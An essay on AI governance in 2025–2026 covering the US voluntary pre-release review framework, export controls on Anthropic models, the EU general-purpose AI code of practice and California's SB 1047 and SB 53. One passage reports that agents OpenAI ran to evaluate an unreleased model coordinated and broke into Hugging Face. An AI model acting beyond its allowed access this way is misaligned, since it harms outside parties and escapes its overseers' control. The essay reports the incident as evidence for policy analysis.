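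The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a tension in the section, which rejects licensing but creates what a workable licensing system would need, a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned of gaps in the voluntary review. A major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Companies that take part could face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. Storing these details in federal systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

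On the day of the signing, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been available to the public, and Mythos 5 was the company's flagship cybersecurity model. Anthropic had to withdraw both. Officials were concerned that a weakness could let users bypass the models' safeguards.

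The department used powers separate from Order 14409, whose framework did not yet exist. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate without an agreed procedure or timetable. According to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, Anthropic announced on 26 June that the department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of government-approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on 1 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

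To return to the market, the company thus had to limit Mythos 5 to a restricted list of users and improve security. This gave officials more control over a release than anything in section 3, and they used that control before the voluntary process began.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its own new model, GPT-5.6, ready that month. It showed the government its plans for the model and what it could do, and officials asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who was taking part. When it announced the limited preview on 26 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

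OpenAI's statement makes this the best-documented case of the government changing a release. The company described the government's intervention as a request and did not mention a legal order. It objected to the precedent and, according to Stratfor, did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

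Axios, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, described the administration's approach in June as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Executives could see that the government cared about a model's hacking ability, but there was no published threshold for how capable a model had to be before officials would step in. The framework was supposed to make these interventions more orderly.

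### Writing the framework

At the start of July, the government was already negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, reported that an announcement might come within a week. The announcement took a month and did not include the text.

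Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Axios also reported that the three had given feedback, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Neither report describes what they asked for or what officials accepted. They could have asked for tighter security around their models, an exemption that suited them, or corrections to technical mistakes. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

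The official confirmed on 3 August that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The next day, administration staff went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Reports seem to differ on what companies had seen before the meeting and how many attended. Semafor wrote that morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of edits, unless officials had changed the draft substantially or Semafor's sources meant only the finished version. Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" also attended, while a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room.

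### What the framework reportedly contains

Everything known about the framework's content comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. People briefed on it said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The national security criterion also seems broader than the one in the order, which selects models by their cyber capabilities alone.

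Three people familiar with the policy confirmed that open-weight models are outside the framework (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. It is unclear how firm the exemption was, because The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the same week that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

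A review before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The arguments for leaving open-weight models out of the review are that they were less capable than the best American closed models in August, and that a voluntary American review would have little influence over the Chinese companies that release many of them.

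Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an opportunity to argue for the exemption. He is a prominent advocate of open models, and he met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the meeting, which Nvidia staff attended. Axios reported these facts in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* but did not claim that Huang had asked for the exemption.

During the review, models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single agency is in charge. The framework also limits access to the models by "employees". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though the wording reported in the press is too brief to be sure. Limiting their access would be a substantial restriction, since companies routinely use unreleased models for their own work.

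Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing a late version helps show what the public will get, because an earlier one may behave differently and lack the final safeguards. It is less useful against dangers that arise inside a company. OpenAI researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to agents that OpenAI had begun running in May to evaluate an unreleased model. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to stop the agents from coordinating.

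### Keeping the text private

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which policymakers and other observers had expected to read. The White House official told Axios only that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Secrecy is easier to defend for test details and security measures than for the definition of a covered model, the timetable, or how a company applies. Publishing the details of a hacking test could help a developer train its model to pass, and a list of security measures could help a thief. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials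 had even told companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework.

Smaller developers complained that they couldn't decide whether to volunteer for a process they had not seen. Some who publish their models' weights also worried that customers might start treating reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid open ones, although the government had never found the open models unsafe. Others pointed out to Nolan that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether customers learn that a model has been reviewed.

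In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) gives the main commercial objection, that the largest companies can prepare for rules their competitors have to guess at. The size of the advantage depends on the unpublished text. A company far behind the frontier may lose little, while one about to release its first highly capable closed model could lose weeks.

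Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that another group, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, was suing federal agencies over the secrecy. The group sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration later that month. In November, the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

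### Reviews since August

The reviews have continued. Google said in July that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model, and he called the process "productive". He was more positive than he had been in June, though he has reasons to be polite because OpenAI needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

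The public cannot easily check such assessments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

The industry's question in May about allied governments proved relevant when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the United States had tested them. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the report, quotes a senior US official describing this as policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model and announced that only a group of US organisations had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said that his staff had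 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed foreign sharing among the unanswered questions about the framework, along with which models it covers and who has read it.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's argument that the review amounts to de facto licensing. He bases this on the sequence of events rather than any single step. Soon after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the government forced one leading company's products off the market. Two weeks later, that company's main rival restricted its own launch at the government's request and waited for clearance. A company in OpenAI's position could reasonably conclude that refusing was too risky, despite section 3's language on voluntary participation.

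People with very different politics reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the scheme a de facto preapproval regime on 26 June, the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Conner worries about abuse, such as a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or holding back a company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make such favouritism harder to detect.

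Defenders of the order can reply that it creates no penalty for a developer that declines a review, and that the controls on Anthropic came from export powers the government already had. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. They can also argue that a temporary restriction on a model with a serious security weakness looks more like a product recall than a licensing decision. The measures lasted less than three weeks for Anthropic's two models and 13 days for OpenAI's. An exemption for open-weight models would also leave a very large gap in a licensing system.

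Companies may fear the arrangement, but they can also gain from it. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and its analysis of the order examines how both industry and the White House might gain power from it. A developer that takes part gets some say over which partners receive its model and can tell customers that the government has examined it. OpenAI supported the May draft before the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, which suggests that coercion doesn't fully explain companies' cooperation, although the Pentagon was already in an open dispute with Anthropic.

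These replies give good reason to doubt that the United States now licenses frontier models in general, but they explain the case of GPT-5.6 less well. OpenAI wanted a general release, said so publicly, and waited until officials agreed. That summer, a leading American developer with a highly capable closed model in practice needed government consent for general release. It also had fewer protections than an ordinary licence applicant, who can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal.

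The argument would be easier to settle if a leading developer released a model that met the secret threshold without offering it for review, and the government did nothing. Outsiders might not know this had happened, because neither side has to disclose a review.

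## Drafting with many participants: the EU code of practice

Several of the companies that saw the unpublished US framework had already taken part in a much more open drafting process in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had about 1,000 participants and went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025. Outsiders can compare the drafts and, in a few cases, find out who asked for a change.

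### Why the AI Act left the details to a code

Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act only during the negotiations, as a regime separate from the rest of the law (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory says in *Coded for Privileged Access* that technology companies lobbied successfully to weaken those rules. In its account, negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

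The act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't settle how thorough an evaluation has to be or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 instead tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. In a background paper, the AI Office (2024) said the code would reflect the state of the art and take diverse views into account. A code is also easier to update than a statute. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop formal technical standards.

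A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty. It calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies. But in its call for participants, the AI Office (2024) reserved that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised European standard, once one exists. Signing therefore makes it easier for a company to show compliance but doesn't guarantee that the AI Office will agree.

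### How the drafting worked

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. Everyone else could comment but had no vote on the text.

The participants split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. These three groups' work applied only to the most advanced models, which the act identifies mainly by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

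Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. On 23 October the chairs held a separate workshop for developers. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified these workshops on the grounds that the code is mainly addressed to developers. The first draft drew on this workshop and a public consultation, so developers had discussed the code directly with the chairs before anyone had seen a draft.

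Each draft then went to the working groups, and participants could send written comments. The chairs held further workshops with developers and met representatives of the EU's national governments before revising the text.

| Stage | Date | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | Opened 30 July 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | About 229 general, plus 150 on risk assessment |
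| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | About 158 general, plus 107 on risk assessment |
| Final text | July 2025 | No further round |

The count for the first draft comes from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The other figures appear in a researcher's request for documents on the website AsktheEU, where he was apparently repeating a list the Commission had sent him. An organisation could have filled in both the general form and the risk assessment form, so adding the two counts would probably overstate the number of contributors.

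Participants and chairs were short of time throughout. Comments on the second draft were due on 15 January, after a period that included Christmas, and participants had 19 days to comment on the third. In their opening statement to the *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had mostly added clarifications and detail because they had so little time after receiving comments on the first draft. They also warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached them. The final text missed the act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

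### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The clearest traceable change concerns discrimination. The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess and reduce. A weaker category covered additional risks that they could consider.

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl, a German campaign group, obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional category. The campaigners conclude that the two competitors coordinated. The companies may instead have copied a trade association's text, though that would still be a form of joint lobbying.

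The third draft moved discrimination to "other types of risk for potential consideration" and left four compulsory risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The drafters had a legal argument for a narrow list. The act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systems that are much older and weaker can also discriminate, so it is debatable whether discrimination is a risk specific to frontier models.

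Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, rejected this reading. Caroli had helped write the act as a European Parliament staff member, and the other two were taking part in drafting the code. They argued that a systemic risk can also come from very wide use of a model, whatever its capabilities. CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told the Commission of their "great concern". Developers weren't united either. In a document titled *EU AI Act*, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which had a place in the developer workshops, also criticised the choice of risks.

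The final text largely kept the change. According to the copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the same four risks are compulsory. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. They then decide whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. A developer can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can consider the risk and conclude that it doesn't qualify.

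Two companies thus asked for a specific change, the next draft made it, and the final text kept most of it. This is much better evidence of industry influence than exists for the shorter review period in the US order, but it doesn't prove that the two papers caused the change. The chairs may have found the legal argument persuasive on its own, and others among the hundreds of submissions may have made it too.

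### External evaluators and performance indicators

Developers had less success in resisting outside tests. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back against external evaluation, though far less than against the copyright rules. Under the third draft, companies were still to have independent experts evaluate models with systemic risk, as the British trade association techUK (2025) noted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought this draft was weaker overall but made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from external assessment.

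Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified. Moving a risk to the optional list could therefore also remove it from external testing.

The final text requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

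A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, which can be one that was already on the market when the Commission published the code. The second is when it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exemptions are practical, since few organisations can test a frontier model and repeating every test for a minor update would waste their time. They also leave the first judgement to the developer. Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't trace either exemption to a particular company.

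The drafters entirely dropped another tool for checking compliance. The second draft contained sample performance indicators, some numerical, and the chairs asked participants to comment on them. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had removed the indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They told participants not to expect indicators in the final text, and it has none.

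It is not clear who asked for the code to leave out fixed numerical targets. Developers had an obvious reason to dislike them, but such targets can also go out of date quickly or reward the wrong kind of testing. Without them, the AI Office has to judge whether a company's methods are "appropriate" or "state of the art". The code defines best practice as the methods that developers of the models it covers accept as best, so the industry's own habits help set the standard. State-of-the-art methods have to go further than best practice, which limits how far companies can lower the standard together.

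### Who could reach the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and several of their sources were anonymous. But some were named participants, and the investigation's account of the developer workshops matches the Commission's announcements.

According to the investigation, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the developer workshops. The remaining 350 or so organisations, among them academics, smaller businesses and rights groups, relied on working groups and large plenary meetings.

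In those meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and others voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. A meeting of hundreds of people needs some limits, but a company with a concern about one clause could discuss it with the chairs, while a charity depended on other participants' votes to get its question answered.

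The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developer workshops with all participants, but insiders told the investigators that it didn't. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

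Google made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by head count, because only a few dozen companies build such models. But head count was a poor measure of influence, because the chairs didn't count votes, and developers had regular small meetings with the drafters and far more staff to read each draft. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the Commission gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the AI Act didn't require.

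Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the developer workshops as an addition to the plenary. The Commission had a reasonable case for holding the workshops, since the drafters needed to know which tests companies could carry out, but this doesn't explain the missing minutes or the late workshop for civil society.

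The chairs responsible for the safety chapter described their work differently than either side did. In a statement accompanying the final text, they said that several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and independent experts had shaped the chapter, and that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, which helps explain why they were willing to ask for costly measures such as outside evaluations.

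### The complaint about the consultancies

The AI Office also hired outside help to run the process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the code would cover:

- Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant and received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code.
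- Intellera belongs to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Insiders said the contractors organised meetings, handled communications, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The last task is the most sensitive, because a busy chair might read only the summary of a submission. The investigators presented no evidence that anyone had slanted a summary.

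Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU conflict-of-interest rules, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict. He thought the ties could still be a political problem and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, citing its clients' privacy, and the other two didn't reply.

In mid-2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. There appears to be no public decision on the complaint. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, presented her annual report for 2025, she described three open inquiries related to AI, and none was about the consultancies, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots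 reshape watchdog's role*. She may have closed an inquiry into the complaint or never opened one.

One of the three concerns the code. A member of the European Parliament had pointed out possible discrepancies between the code and the act, including on reporting energy use. Anjinho asked the Commission for more clarity, as described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

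### Why signatures gave developers leverage

A voluntary code is of little use to the Commission if the main developers refuse to sign, because the AI Office would then have to examine each company's own method of complying. Developers could read every draft before deciding whether to sign, and some openly used this as leverage. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

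Civil society groups had nothing to withhold that mattered as much as the companies' signatures. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, but others stayed because they feared that leaving would produce an even weaker text. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign.

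The US government added pressure with a letter to the Commission opposing the code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden".

The companies' leverage had limits, because refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt them from the AI Act. The Commission can also give the code more formal legal status by adopting an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure.

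According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, even though the drafters had softened the text after its threat. X, the Elon Musk company linked to the developer xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that this chapter was not the main obstacle for every company.

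### Enforcement since August 2026

The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also mentions more than 180 signatories of a separate code of practice on labelling AI-generated content.

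Companies prepared for the date. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) described how OpenAI matched its safety, security and transparency work to the code. Signing is convenient for companies because it gives them a common list against which to present their practices, but what they present remains their own account until the AI Office checks it.

The AI Office has limited capacity for checks. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs had recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and make its recruitment more like UK AISI's, with higher pay and faster hiring.

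The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have either signed the code or found another way to meet the requirements its three chapters cover. It had also opened a whistleblower channel, which the chairs had asked for in July 2025.

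The Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies because they had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. A separate set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

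If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation and, in serious cases, restrict a model in the EU. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. The office can use its questions about external evaluations to find out how often those companies have relied on the code's two exemptions.

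## How experts and companies shaped US state laws and bills in Congress

American legislators, like the drafters of the EU code, had to choose between writing detailed safety rules themselves and letting developers write their own. California has the fullest public record of how they chose, and readers can compare the companies' letters with the amendments that followed.

### What SB 1047 required

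State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that back it. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 was sponsored by three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down, according to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed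 an unreasonable risk of such harm, required outside audits and created a state board. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences.

Several leading developers already had voluntary safety frameworks. The bill's main change was to let the state judge whether a company's precautions were good enough and sue before anything had gone wrong.

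### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) objected to that power in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company agreed that developers lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

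Anthropic proposed that developers publish a protocol and decide for themselves what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or that lied about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it wanted.

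Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later. Calvin, then a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes from that sponsor's point of view in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over three of its duties and the supervising board grew from 5 to 9 members |
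| Restrict enforcement before harm occurs | Fines only for actual harm or imminent risk, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Consider the quality of a protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing and models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Not adopted |
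| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Lighter duties for contractors, but the protections stayed broad |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Anthropic's influence is clearer than anyone's in the EU case, where the chairs never said whose request had moved discrimination off the compulsory list. Other companies sought changes too, and Calvin credits start-ups and larger companies with the removal of the pricing rules. Legislators went further than Anthropic wanted on audits, replacing optional guidance for auditors with binding regulations.

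On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the company's own version. Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was "not certain of this". CalMatters (2024) counted the company among the bill's supporters, which overstated how firm its position was.

### The opponents and the veto

Google, Meta, OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, according to CalMatters. Opponents argued that it would burden start-ups and discourage companies from releasing open models. Elon Musk supported it.

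OpenAI (2024) sent a letter on the same day as Anthropic's second. It argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle weapons risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California. OpenAI was objecting to state regulation itself, so amending the bill could not satisfy it. The California Chamber of Commerce was blunter, telling legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

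Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. The legislature passed it anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how capabilities were developing. But he rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that California did have a role in regulating national security risks and might need to act alone if Congress did not.

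### The governor's working group

Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out what such a law should be based on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) lists its three leaders as Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The two lead writers worked at Stanford and Carnegie. None of these five represented a frontier developer, though Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

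The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that developers would manage their own risks but have to disclose enough for others to check. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

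The report cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer, to explain why disclosure mattered. The group recommended transparency about risks and safeguards, incident reporting and third-party assessments. It also warned against relying on any single threshold to decide which models a law covers, and wanted governments to be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures.

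### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report came out, he expanded it to require developers to publish safety protocols, produce a report for each new model and report serious incidents. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added annual outside audits, which it presented as one of the working group's recommendations. The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

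Legislators removed the audit requirement from California's SB 53 less than two months after adding it. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) states that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the annual revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but they still had to send the state confidential summaries.

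The Attorney General also lost the power to update which developers the law covers. A state department now only recommends updates to the legislature each year, a much slower process than the working group had in mind. One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The committee doesn't say who asked for each change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations wanted amendments. The final text appeared less than a week before the 11 September hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

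SB 1047 started with advocates' text, which companies then tried to change. For SB 53, experts first set out principles in a public draft, so legislators could defend each duty in the bill by pointing to a report the governor had commissioned. That probably made another veto harder. Advocates still mattered, since two of the three groups behind SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. Expert backing did not protect the report's recommendation on audits in the final negotiations.

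SB 53 looks a lot like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. Developers write their own frameworks, the state mainly checks whether they publish and follow them, and most incidents have a 15-day reporting deadline. The main difference is that SB 53 lacks the rule Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic still endorsed the bill and praised it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

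Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts most of its duties on the richest developers. He thus accepted the focus on large models that he had criticised in the earlier bill, but SB 53 requires much less of developers.

### New York and Illinois

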